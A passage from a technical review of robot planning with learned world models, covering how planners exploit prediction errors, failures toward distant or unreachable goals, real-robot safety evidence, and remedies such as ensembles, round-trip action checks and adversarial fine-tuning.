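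Another test used PushT goals 60 actions away instead of 30, with plans twice as long so that one plan could still reach the goal. DINO-WM solved 7 of 32 problems, and 13 of its 25 failures were scoring failures, up from 3 of 20 at the shorter distance. Its prediction errors probably accumulated over the longer plans. With JEPA-WM, 18 of the 19 failures were still search failures. The goals were still reachable, so these results show the effect of distance rather than of unreachability.

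Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far ahead a target can be before a short plan of fixed length stops being useful. They compared the next five control steps of an expert demonstration with 100 random sequences. They call the ranking reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's. Their best model overall, built on the video encoder V-JEPA 2.1, met this standard for targets up to ten control steps away. Across the five encoders they tested, the limit ranged from five to ten steps, while the experts took 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks.

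A predictor 81 times larger had a lower validation loss but the same range. But when the model predicted all the way to the target, its ranking was reliable for targets at least 20 steps away. This suggests that plan length is the main limit, which agrees with the earlier result that even a perfect simulator succeeds much less often when the target lies beyond the plan. However, comparing an expert with random actions is easier than comparing the plans a planner considers, because CEM searches for plans with low predicted costs. The reliable range for planning could therefore be shorter.

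They also ran the planner toward distant goals:

| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| One search without feedback | 23% |
| Short plans with replanning | 30% |
| Plans that extend as far as the goal | 47% |
| Short plans toward nearby expert subgoals | 76% |

Longer plans accumulate more prediction error, yet they raised success from 30% to 47%. In this test, a planning horizon too short to reach the goal reduced success more than the added errors did. Longer plans also took six times as much computation, and more than half of the attempts still failed, for reasons that can't be determined from these rates.

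Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that a planner can fail on a reachable goal with perfect predictions and a perfect search. In their example, an agent moves along the curve (s, s²) toward the goal at (2, 4). Each action increases s by at most 1/8, and a plan has five actions. At s = −1, the agent is at (−1, 1), and its squared distance to the goal is

(−1 − 2)² + (1 − 4)² = 18.

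The longest possible plan takes it to s = −0.375, at (−0.375, 0.141), where the squared distance is about 20.5. Shorter movements also increase the distance. The best plan is therefore to stand still, and replanning produces the same plan every time, even though the curve leads to the goal.

LeWM fails in a similar way when planning five actions at a time toward goals 100 to 150 actions away. On PushT, Liu and colleagues found that CEM failed in 125 of 128 attempts, and 100 of these failures showed little relevant movement near the end. When they replaced the final goal with a nearby image from a recorded route, the same model solved 69.5% of the problems instead of 2.3%.

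A goal beyond the horizon can thus lead to different behavior. Most failed runs on PushT stalled, while most on TwoRoom ended farther from the goal than they began. For a real robot, stalling would usually be safer than moving away, but neither study measured speed, force or collisions.

### Two explanations for the failures on Wall

Tian and colleagues attribute most of DINO-WM's failures in the Wall environment to false predictions. Jia and colleagues classify 19 of 25 failures as search failures, but the two groups ran different experiments.

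| | Tian and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Original DINO-WM release | JEPA-WM release |
| Problems | 148 | 64 |
| Actions per plan | 25 | 30 |
| Elites per iteration | 30 | 10 |
| Success of the final plan | 39% | 61% |
| Failures blamed on the model | 64 of 90 | 6 of 25 |

Both searches used 30 iterations of 300 samples, so the number of evaluated plans doesn't explain the disagreement. The weights and settings probably matter more, since Zhang and Li got a success rate (64.6%) close to Jia and colleagues' when they used the same weights, plan length and number of elites.

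The two definitions also overlap. In an invented example, CEM finds a working plan with a predicted cost of 0.5, then moves to a failing plan with a predicted cost of 0.2. The scripted path through the door has a predicted cost of 0.05. Tian and colleagues would call the final plan adversarial because it replaced a working plan. Jia and colleagues would call it a search failure because the scripted path still has the lowest predicted cost.

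There is strong evidence that false predictions caused failures with the original weights, because training on corrected position labels removed most of the failures without any change to the planner. With the other weights, the scripted path had at most half the predicted cost of CEM's lowest-cost final candidate in the 19 search failures, so CEM clearly missed a plan that the model ranked better. But Jia and colleagues recorded only the final candidates on Wall. An earlier candidate could have had an even lower predicted cost, and early false predictions could have steered the search away from the door. Applying both tests to the same weights and problems would show how many failures meet both definitions.

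### Physically impossible goals

None of these experiments was designed to test a physically impossible goal. The known-solution probe can't label failures on such a goal, because there is no solution to score. On Wall with the door shut, one could instead use a simulator to render the agent at every position it can reach and find m, the lowest true cost any plan can attain. Any predicted cost below m is an underestimate, so executing the plans with such predictions would show what the model's underestimates lead to.

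The RoboCasa results suggest a second measure, comparing the planner with a robot that stands still. If the goal is impossible, both have a success rate of zero, but one could still count how often the planner leaves the robot farther from the goal than it started and measure how much the robot moves.

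## What happens when such plans reach a real robot

A failed plan in a simulator only lowers the success rate, but on a real robot the consequences range from an arm that stops short of a cup to an injured person. The robot can fail its task, move erratically, exceed a safety limit or cause harm, and each of these can happen without the next. For example, an arm that stays still fails safely, while one that scrapes along the table on its way to the goal may still count as a success. An arm that exceeds its force limit may shut down before anything breaks.

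*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wrong prediction could lead to harm. In its hypothetical example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay leaves too little time to stop. Harm could be avoided at any of these steps. For example, the planner might choose another path or the brakes might act in time, so the number of false plans is a poor measure of the number of accidents.

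### From the plan to the motors

The planner usually doesn't control the motors directly. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), an action is seven numbers that give the change in the hand's position (three), its orientation (three) and the gripper (one). A low-level controller then computes the joint torques that produce this movement. A false plan can therefore specify the wrong movement but not arbitrary torques.

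Some robots lack this buffer. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot whose learned policy sets the motor torques itself, so an extreme output goes straight to the wheels.

Most planners also limit the actions they consider. V-JEPA 2-AC samples only actions that move the hand by at most about 13 cm. (The paper describes the limit as an L1 ball of radius 7.5 cm, which would allow no move longer than 7.5 cm. The 13 cm figure fits a limit of 7.5 cm on each axis, since 7.5 × √3 ≈ 13.) The planner in *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) redraws any sampled action that falls outside a permitted range. Both papers describe the limit as a way to keep the model's inputs close to its training data. Such limits also make the robot somewhat safer, but a 13 cm move down into the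 table is still allowed. Ordinary actions can also combine into a bad plan, as they did on Cube.

The controller determines how fast the arm makes a 13 cm move. One action in the training data spans a quarter of a second, so at that pace the arm would move at about half a meter per second. It then waits about 16 seconds for the next plan. A pick-and-place attempt with 18 actions therefore takes around five minutes, which gives an operator plenty of time to press the stop button, but a faster planner would take that time away.

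The robot's hand can also travel farther before the planner receives a new image if the robot executes more actions at a time. V-JEPA 2-AC executes one action, which moves the hand at most 13 cm. Five such actions could move it 65 cm. *WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) executes 0.4 seconds of motion at a time. Its planner chooses points on a smooth curve, because optimizing every action separately can produce jerky motion.

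If something blocks the arm, how hard the arm pushes depends on its low-level controller. Suppose the controller pulls the hand toward its commanded position like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per meter (an invented value). If an obstacle blocks a 13 cm move at the start, the hand pushes on it with 65 newtons. The force stays at 65 newtons if the next 13 cm command is added to the hand's measured position, but doubles if it is added to the previous commanded position, because the target moves another 13 cm into the obstacle. The V-JEPA 2-AC robots wait for each action to finish before they accept another. If an obstacle kept an action from finishing, the outcome would depend on whether the program kept waiting, gave up or sent the next command anyway.

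A separate limit on force or speed can stop the arm at this point, so that a dangerous push ends as a task failure. The planner may choose the same push again after a restart, because the latent distance has no term for that limit.

### Replanning toward a goal that stays out of reach

New images help most when the robot is wrong about the current state. Ebert and colleagues tested this by having a robot push objects 15 cm or 30 cm and comparing three ways of updating its estimate of the object's position before each new plan.

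| Source of the object's current position | 15 cm pushes | 30 cm pushes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier prediction | 83% | 20% |
| A standard tracking program | 83% | 45% |
| A network that matches the new image to the start and goal images | 83% | 66% |

On the long pushes, the robot succeeded less than a third as often when it relied on old predictions. In another trial, a person knocked a stuffed animal out of the gripper, and the robot grasped it again and carried it to the goal.

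Replanning can also compensate for some errors in the model. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer the direction of the robot's axes from the camera image, and its estimate is somewhat off, by an amount that depends on the camera's position. If the estimate is off by 20 degrees, the hand sets off 20 degrees to one side of the goal, but a short step still brings it closer by about 94% of the step's length (cos 20° ≈ 0.94). The next plan starts from the new position, so the hand curves in toward the goal. This works because the arm still moves roughly as the model predicts.

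An obstacle that the model ignores is a different case, and it rests on argument because none of these robot studies tested a permanently unreachable goal. In the toy line example, the agent is at 0, a wall is at 1, the goal is at 3, and the model never learned about the wall. Each plan has five equal actions, and the agent executes only the first.

| Plan | Position before | Predicted end | First action | Position after |
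|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

From the third plan on, the image and the model's weights stay the same, so only the random samples differ from one search to the next. The planner has the agent's exact position, but the model still predicts that the next push will take the agent through the wall. If the model also falsely predicts two equally good routes, say to the left and right of an obstacle, the different samples might make the arm start left, replan, and start right. The arm would then move erratically even though each action was small.

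A robot pursuing an unreachable goal keeps acting until a time limit, an operator or a safety stop ends the attempt. If the goal were reachable, one lucky search could also end it by finding a real route. If each action independently had a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action would be 17% over 18 actions and 63% over 100. Independence is a rough assumption because a stuck robot keeps meeting nearly the same situation, where a repeated push would probably be harmless every time or damaging every time.

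Frequent replanning may also keep the robot from ever acting on the false prediction. If the model predicts an impossible jump in the fifth action and the robot executes only the first, each new plan can postpone the jump again. The robot then makes small, correctly predicted movements and never reaches the goal. A program comparing each new image with its prediction would find no error. If the robot executed all five actions, it would attempt the jump.

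A model with some memory might escape the loop. The model in *WorldPlanner* receives past images and actions as well as the current image, so it could learn that an arm that has just failed to move will probably fail again, but only if the recordings contain such episodes.

### Robot trials of planners with learned models

*Visual Foresight* is the oldest of these systems. A robot collected its own training data by acting at random among hundreds of objects, and a network learned to predict the next camera images. The user set a goal by marking where an object should go, supplying an image, or giving a few examples of success. CEM searched for actions, and the robot executed the first action of the best-scoring sampled sequence. Because it didn't use the average of the elites, it lacked the protection that averaging gives against narrow regions of model error.

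On 16 tasks, including grasping, pushing and folding cloth, the system brought the object close enough to its goal in 75% of trials, compared with 18.75% for a scripted grasp-and-carry routine. Both ran without visual feedback, so replanning did not contribute to the result. Ebert and colleagues also measured something close to an unwanted side effect, in eight arrangements where the robot had to push one object without moving another. On average, the target ended 10.6 pixels closer to its goal (in images 64 pixels wide), and the other object drifted 1.5 pixels. We can't tell from the average whether the robot nudged the other object slightly in every trial or hit it hard in one.

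Of the real-robot tests, the V-JEPA 2-AC trials used the planner most like those in the simulation studies. Engineers trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and ran it on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in that video. CEM drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, so it compared about as many candidates as in the DINO-WM setup. But each plan contained only seven numbers (a single action) instead of 50, so the search had much less room to find errors in the predictor.

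| Task | Lab 1 | Lab 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Grasp a cup | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Grasp a box | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Move a held cup | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Move a held box | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pick and place a cup | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pick and place a box | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

That makes 97 successes and 43 failures in 140 trials. The paper attributes failures to imprecise actions, such as fingers that miss the rim of the cup or don't open wide enough for the box. It doesn't break down the failures by how the arm moved, though these sound like ordinary misses. It does plot the hand's distance to the goal for three reaching tasks. The distance fell at every step and ended below 4 cm.

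One plot of the predicted cost also suggests a safer error, in which the robot moves too little. The correct action was a 10 cm move, but the predicted cost was lowest at about 5 cm, so the robot would have closed the gap over several steps. In the RoboCasa simulation, the same model's errors favored movements that were too large.

The robot could produce every scene shown in the goal images, but the pick-and-place protocol could still make a goal unreachable by accident. The planner's goal was an image of the grasped object for the first four actions, then an image of the object near its destination, and later a third image. Each plan covered only one action, so if the hand failed to grasp the object in the first four, no plan could produce the scene in the second image. Eleven of the 40 pick-and-place trials failed, and some may have failed this way. Recordings of any that did would show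 what the arm did while its goal was out of reach.

*WorldPlanner* uses a tree search to combine short sequences of movements into long plans. An action sampler, trained on about four hours of unstructured play, proposes the movements. Khorrambakht and colleagues argue that the sampler reduces false predictions because the planner considers only actions like those in the training data. They used the method to push a T-shaped block, cubes and a chain, but they didn't run the planner without the sampler, so the size of the sampler's effect is unknown.

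Their main comparison also can't reveal exploitation, because they carried out the plans inside the world model instead of on the robot. A plan that worked only because the model was wrong would count as a success. They tested 100 starting positions of the T-shaped block. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the better version of the planner solved 92% of the problems, and the best imitation policy solved 70%. They show runs on the real arm from three starting poses, all with the reachable goal of pushing the block to the center of the board. Snapshots of these runs show that the method can work, but three runs are too few to establish how often it fails.

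### Collisions with objects the model had never seen

*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains the only count of physical collisions. A Fanuc arm had to carry a toy pepper from a cutting board to a pan. An imitation policy proposed several plans, the world model DINO-WM predicted what each would look like, and a vision-language model chose one or rejected them all. The researchers then added objects that the world model had never seen, including a kettle, a pressure cooker and a cardboard box. These objects warped or vanished in the predicted images, so a plan that would hit one could look safe.

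The remedy first identifies the objects that become distorted and paints them out of the current image. DINO-WM then predicts the outcome for the cleaned image, and the program pastes the objects back into the result. If the gripper then appears to pass through the box, the vision-language model treats this as a collision and rejects the plan, whereas on the Wall task such a prediction made a plan attractive. A second alternative discarded predictions for inputs too far from the training data. Each method had ten trials.

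| Method | Successes | Collisions | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM alone | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Discarding unfamiliar inputs | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Painting out unfamiliar objects | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The last column follows from the other two, because a trial with a collision didn't count as a success. The method that discards unfamiliar inputs failed every time but collided only once. Ranking by success alone would put it last, behind the method with four collisions.

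With so few trials, the difference between four collisions and one could easily be chance (p = 0.30 by Fisher's exact test). The cause of each collision is also uncertain. The world model may have erased the obstacle, the vision-language model may have misread a correct prediction, or the policy may have proposed no safe plan. Chen and colleagues show an example of an erased obstacle but don't report how many of the four collisions had each cause. They also don't report the force of impact or any damage.

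### A filter that learns from prediction errors

A safety filter replaces a robot's intended action with a safer one when the intended action looks dangerous. Some filters use a world model to judge the danger, so a model that underestimates it can delay the intervention. Cao and Bansal (2026) address this in *When World Models Lie* by comparing the model's predictions with what the robot then observes.

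Their filter relies on a learned safety value V(z), which is negative if the robot can no longer avoid failure from state z. An ordinary filter evaluates V at the predicted next state ẑ and intervenes if the value falls to a threshold. Cao and Bansal instead use the worst value among all states near the prediction:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

The radius q depends on recent prediction errors. The program raises its coverage target when an error exceeds the current radius and lowers it when an error stays inside. With the paper's settings, an error outside the radius raises the target four times as much as an error inside lowers it, so the radius settles where about one prediction in five falls outside it. A fixed maximum keeps the filter from becoming too cautious.

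Two of the three experiments were simulations. In the first, once a car entered a slippery zone, it drove 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. Another filter, UNISafe, measures disagreement among several networks, but the networks made similar wrong predictions and the car crashed. The new filter detected the error and steered the car away. In the second, a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled the arm. The new filter completed the most attempts and failed less often than the other two filters.

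In the third experiment, a real Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws with each of four filters under three conditions (normal, a sudden jerk and delayed images). Each condition had 20 throws that would succeed and 20 that would fail, making 480 runs in all. With delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter.

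The researchers selected half the throws because those throws failed, so these runs can't provide a failure rate for ordinary use. The "safety violation" was a tomato missing the can, a stand-in for a dangerous event. No planner searched for actions toward a goal image, so the runs also don't measure how planners exploit model errors.

The accompanying guarantee is also weak at the settings used on the robot. For a run of 150 steps (ten seconds), it ensures with 75% probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of steps. It does not bound the number of accidents. The radius also grows only after an observed error, so it would not grow in response to a false prediction about a step that the planner keeps postponing.

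### Is there a rate of unsafe actions?

None of these studies provides enough evidence to estimate how often planners cause unsafe actions on real robots by exploiting errors in their models. The studies also weren't designed to test unreachable goals.

| Study | Runs on a real robot | Goals | Outcomes in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebert and colleagues | 16 mixed tasks and 35 pushing tasks per method, among others | Intended to be reachable | Final distance of objects |
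| *V-JEPA 2* | 140 | Images of reachable scenes | Success |
| Khorrambakht and colleagues | 3 starting poses shown | Reachable | Snapshots of the motion |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 per method | A feasible task described in words | Success and collisions |
| Cao and Bansal | 480 replays | None, since the arm replayed recorded throws | Tomato in or outside the can |

The closest available estimate of a collision rate is the four collisions in ten trials with DINO-WM, which has a 95% interval of 12% to 74%. The researchers had deliberately filled the scene with unfamiliar objects. The estimate is also per attempt, and each attempt contains many actions.

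The collisions probably had more to do with ordinary prediction error than with exploitation. An unfamiliar kettle can corrupt the predictions for every plan, including one picked at random. Exploitation would mean that the model underestimated the cost of the chosen plan by more than it does for a typical plan from the same state. Measuring this on a robot would require executing some randomly chosen plans too and comparing the errors. The V-JEPA 2 team measured errors on random movements, about 200 for each camera position, and the model's estimate of a 5 cm movement was off by about 1.6 cm on average. No search selected those movements, so this is ordinary error. Nobody measured the corresponding error for the movements the planner chose.

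Wang and colleagues distinguish failures that arise on their own from those in which someone manipulates the data or the robot's observations. A planner can produce an adversarial plan without any attacker, just by searching with a flawed model. The success rate of an attack depends on the attacker's skill and access, so it would be a poor guide to how often a planner fails when no one is attacking it.

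Even if every study counted unsafe motion, larger trials would be needed. If none of the 140 V-JEPA 2-AC runs had involved unsafe motion, the true rate could still be as high as 2% per run (with 95% confidence). It would take about 3,000 runs without an incident to show that fewer than one run in a thousand is unsafe.

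## Methods that steer planners away from false predictions

Limiting the size of actions fixed only some of the failing plans on Wall, and no novelty score reliably identified the rest. Other methods change the planner's objective, retrain the world model or use recorded demonstrations. Researchers tested these methods in simulation, almost always with reachable goals, so how each would behave with an unreachable goal has to be inferred.

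### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

The oldest of these remedies is to train several networks on the same recordings and distrust predictions on which they disagree. In PETS (Chua et al., 2018), CEM scores a plan by its average return across all the networks' predictions. Suppose four of five networks predict a cost of 5 for a plan that runs into a wall, and the fifth wrongly predicts 0.1. The average is about 4.0, so the error has little effect on the plan's score.

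Two methods from 2020 also penalize uncertainty. In MOPO, Yu and colleagues reduce the predicted reward by a penalty that grows with the model's estimated uncertainty. In MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, the agent goes to a halting state with a very low reward if the model's networks disagree by more than a set threshold. Both methods train a policy instead of searching for a plan at each decision, but a planner can use the same kind of penalty.

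For DINO-WM on Wall, Tian and colleagues retrained the predictor four times, added the original as a fifth, and penalized plans on which the five predictions disagreed. This raised CEM's success rate after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.61, compared with 0.52 for clipping the actions and 0.56 for stopping the search early. The method requires four extra training runs and about five times as many predictions per plan.

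An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its networks share, as in the simulated driving test by Cao and Bansal. The five predictors on Wall presumably learned from the same wrong position labels, so it is a little surprising that the penalty helped as much as it did. It may have helped because the failing plans used oversized actions, on which the networks had little data, so their predictions could easily differ.

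When the goal cannot be reached, the penalty favors plans for which the networks predict similar outcomes. If they all predict that the agent will stop at a closed door, the planner will probably leave the agent near the door. But if they all predict that it will pass through, the penalty is zero and the planner still chooses the plan based on this false prediction.

### Inferring the actions from the predicted states

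A plan contains something that an adversarial image doesn't, namely the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted result. An inverse-dynamics network estimates which action leads from one state to the next. It learns from pairs of consecutive recorded images, and a planner can use it as follows:

1. Run a candidate plan through the world model and keep every predicted state.
2. For each pair of consecutive predicted states, estimate the action that connects them.
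3. Compare the estimate with the planned action, and average the squared differences over the plan. Call the result the residual, r.
4. Add r, multiplied by a weight, to the predicted cost, and rank the plans by the total.

Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026), in *ACID*, introduced this penalty for planning with world models. They report better planning with four world models on six tasks, including deformable objects and visual navigation. Their planner also matched the ordinary planner's accuracy with substantially less computation.

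The check runs into a difficulty with models such as DINO-WM and LeWM, which predict one state for every five actions. Suppose an agent moves along a line by the amount of each action, and the model predicts that five actions take it from 0 to 5. The two states determine only the sum of the actions, so the actions could be 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 or 2, 0, 1, 2, 0. A network that has to output all five actions does best by predicting their average, which is 1 for each.

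| Planned actions | Real end | Predicted end | Squared error, single actions | Squared error, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The model is right about the first plan and wrong about the second, but a check on single actions penalizes both plans almost equally. Tian and colleagues prove that the error over single actions is always the sum of two parts. One is the squared error of the summed actions, divided by the number of actions (25/5 for the second plan). The other comes from how unevenly the actions are spread within the block (4 for the first plan), which can't be determined from the two states. On TwoRoom, a network explained 96% of the variance in the sums and none of the variance in the single actions.

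Their version, the round-trip check, therefore compares only the sums. The planner minimizes

ĉ(a) + β · [σ(ĉ)/σ(r)] · r(a),

where σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current iteration. The ratio puts the residual on the same scale as the predicted cost, and β sets how much it counts. Tian and colleagues chose β on about 50 separate problems per task. The extra network trains in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and it adds 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time.

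| Task | Replanning | CEM | With a check on single actions | With a check on sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | No | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Cube | No | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| TwoRoom | No | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Wall | Yes | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Cube | Yes | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | Yes | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The check on single actions uses ACID's target and published weights but the network from Tian and colleagues, so it isn't a full test of ACID.

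On Wall without replanning, the check on sums cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Planning with the check succeeded 76% of the time, close to the 82% that Tian and colleagues reached by correcting the position labels, even though using the check doesn't require knowing about the labeling error. With replanning, the gain on Wall almost disappears because a second plan usually succeeds when the first fails. But the first plan alone solved 66% of the problems with the check and 54% without it.

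On Wall, success with the check still fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when CEM ran for 60 iterations instead of 30. The residual also comes from a learned network, so a planner that minimizes it can exploit that network's errors as well as the world model's. Doubling the iterations made little difference on Cube and TwoRoom.

### Where the check helps and where it hurts

Tian and colleagues also applied the check to the other combinations of model, task and planner. The table gives success rates without replanning.

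| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
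| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helped the planners that often lost working plans and mostly hurt the others. Across the fourteen settings, the rank correlation between the adversarial rate and the gain is 0.85, partly because a planner that already solves every PointMaze problem cannot improve. Reacher is an exception, with an adversarial rate of 47% but a gain of only 0.04. Its actions are joint torques, whose effects don't simply add up over five steps.

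The scaling may explain some of the losses. It gives the residual the same influence in every search, even when all the candidates agree well with their predictions and the remaining differences are mostly noise. The planner then gives up some predicted progress toward the goal without any benefit.

Tian and colleagues therefore advise measuring the adversarial rate first and not modifying planners whose rate is low. This is easy in a simulator, but on a robot, 50 problems with 30 plans each would require 1,500 executions, many of which would fail.

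The check also depends on how far apart the two states are. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) tests an inverse network on states ten steps apart. The network's R² (1 for a perfect estimate, 0 for always guessing the mean) was −4.55 on Cube and −16.8 on PushT. These estimates are too poor for checking a plan, but the paper uses them only as a starting point for CEM, and average success still rose from 61.5% to 73.0%.

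### Consistent plans that are still false

The round-trip check compares a plan with its own prediction, not with what would actually happen. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) applies a similar score to networks that generate an action and an imagined future together. It describes a high score as a sign that the two are compatible descriptions of the same motion, but both can still be wrong.

In the toy example of a line with a wall at 1 and a goal at 3, the planned actions add up to 3, and the model wrongly predicts that the agent ends at 3. An inverse network that has learned to measure displacement also infers a sum of 3, so the residual is zero and the check misses the error. The success on Wall doesn't rule out this kind of miss, because the failing plans that Tian and colleagues traced there used actions too large for the predicted movement, and the check can detect that mismatch.

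The penalty is less likely to change the planner's choice when the goal is unreachable, even if the false plan has a high residual. Suppose the residual has a weight of 1, and a false plan has a predicted cost of 0.10 and a residual of 0.45, for a total of 0.55. If an accurately predicted plan has a predicted cost of 0.30 and a residual of 0.05, its total is 0.35 and the planner chooses it. If the goal is unreachable and the best accurately predicted plan has a predicted cost of 1.00 and the same residual of 0.05, its total is 1.05 and the planner chooses the false plan. The residuals still differ by 0.40, but the difference in predicted cost has grown from 0.20 to 0.90. In practice the weight changes with the spread of the candidates, so only an experiment could show how often this happens.

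### Retraining the world model

Correcting a model's errors prevents planners from exploiting them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, by Parthasarathy, Kalra, Agrawal and colleagues, fine-tunes DINO-WM in two ways. One is online fine-tuning, in which a gradient planner searches for a route from the start to the end of a recorded trajectory. The method then runs the plan in the simulator and adds the real outcome to the training data, so the model learns what happens when the agent follows the planner's mistaken plans.

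Adversarial fine-tuning needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it looks for the small changes δ_z and δ_a to the embedding and the action that most increase the prediction error. It then trains the predictor f to output the recorded next state anyway:

minimize over f the average of  max ‖f(z_t + δ_z, a_t + δ_a) − z_{t+1}‖²,

where the maximum runs over all changes within a fixed size. In practice one gradient step approximates it. This smooths the predicted cost, so gradient descent gets stuck less often. However, a slightly different action really leads to a slightly different state, so the training target is only approximately right. It could be badly wrong near a contact, where small changes in the action matter most.

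In the table, the first number in each cell is the success rate for a single plan, and the second is the rate with replanning.

| Task | Planner | Original model | Online | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Adam | 54% / 76% | 52% / 76% | 82% / 92% |
| PushT | CEM | 78% / 92% | 90% / 92% | 94% / 92% |
| PointMaze | Adam | 24% / 68% | 14% / 88% | 70% / 94% |
| PointMaze | CEM | 90% / 90% | 62% / 96% | 88% / 98% |
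| Wall | Adam | 10% / 80% | 18% / 80% | 34% / 94% |
| Wall | CEM | 74% / 82% | 54% / 90% | 30% / 94% |

Adversarial fine-tuning clearly helped the gradient planner. With replanning, Adam matched or came close to CEM on all three tasks in about a tenth of the time. The gains for CEM were smaller and less consistent. On Wall, the success rate of CEM's single plans fell from 74% with the original model to 30% after adversarial fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues measured only 39% for the original model with a search of the same size, so the true drop may be smaller. With replanning, CEM's success rate rose from 82% to 94%, but these figures don't show how often the single plans fail.

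In a revised version of the paper, Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that online fine-tuning is ineffective for gradient planning. It didn't narrow the gap between the model and the simulator, but adversarial fine-tuning did. They infer that missing data may not be the main cause of that gap. On a data-center GPU, adversarial fine-tuning took 14 minutes per pass through the data on Wall and two hours on PointMaze. They also found that perturbing the embeddings too strongly made planning worse.

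None of these results shows how often a longer search loses a working plan. The goals came from recorded trajectories, so the agent could reach them. Small changes to recorded steps won't teach the model about a wall that the agent never touches in the recordings. Online fine-tuning might, if the planner also received unreachable goals during training, because the simulator would then produce the missing examples of the agent stopping at the wall.

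*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces another training method, which directly targets wrong rankings of actions. It treats each recorded next state as a goal. The recorded action reaches that goal, so no other action should have a lower predicted distance to it. Wang, Gao and colleagues found model exploitation within a single prediction step, where some actions near the recorded one had a lower predicted distance but produced states farther from the goal when executed in the simulator.

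Their remedy takes one gradient step from the recorded action toward a lower prediction error. If the actions found this way have a lower average error than the recorded ones, they add the difference to the training loss. Adversarial fine-tuning searches instead for changes that raise the error, and makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the action. Wang, Gao and colleagues penalize the model when it favors the wrong action.

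They added the penalty to LeWM and to SMWM, a similar model that already learns to infer actions from pairs of states during training. The starred tasks use stricter rules because random actions solve 30% of TwoRoom and 43% of Cube under the usual rules.

| Task | LeWM | LeWM with the penalty | SMWM | SMWM with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom* | 73.8% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 95.8% |
| Reacher | 67.0% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 71.4% |
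| PushT | 81.0% | 83.2% | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| Cube* | 30.8% | 34.0% | 66.2% | 72.4% |

Every entry improved, mostly by 2 to 6 points. Each rate averages five planner runs with one trained model, so the rates don't measure how much results vary by chance between training runs. On Cube, switching from LeWM to SMWM matters far more than adding the penalty. The penalty covers only actions close to recorded ones, but CEM can search well beyond them.

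### Planning with demonstrations

If recordings of successful behavior exist, the planner can use them in place of random samples. Jia and colleagues searched demonstrations for stretches of actions that began and ended with the robot near its current position and its goal position. They then tried four uses of these stretches:

- **Warm start**: replace 100 of CEM's first 300 samples with retrieved sequences, then search as usual.
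- **Expand**: add the retrieved sequences to CEM's final candidates and execute the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- **Restrict**: let the model choose among the retrieved sequences only.
- **Average**: execute the mean of the 30 nearest sequences without using the model.

Averaging was expected to work best where the model ranks plans badly, as on Metaworld. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging 30 sequences solved 127. Using the model to choose among the same 30 sequences solved 84 tasks with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. Warm-starting the planner from those sequences solved 92 and 89, respectively.

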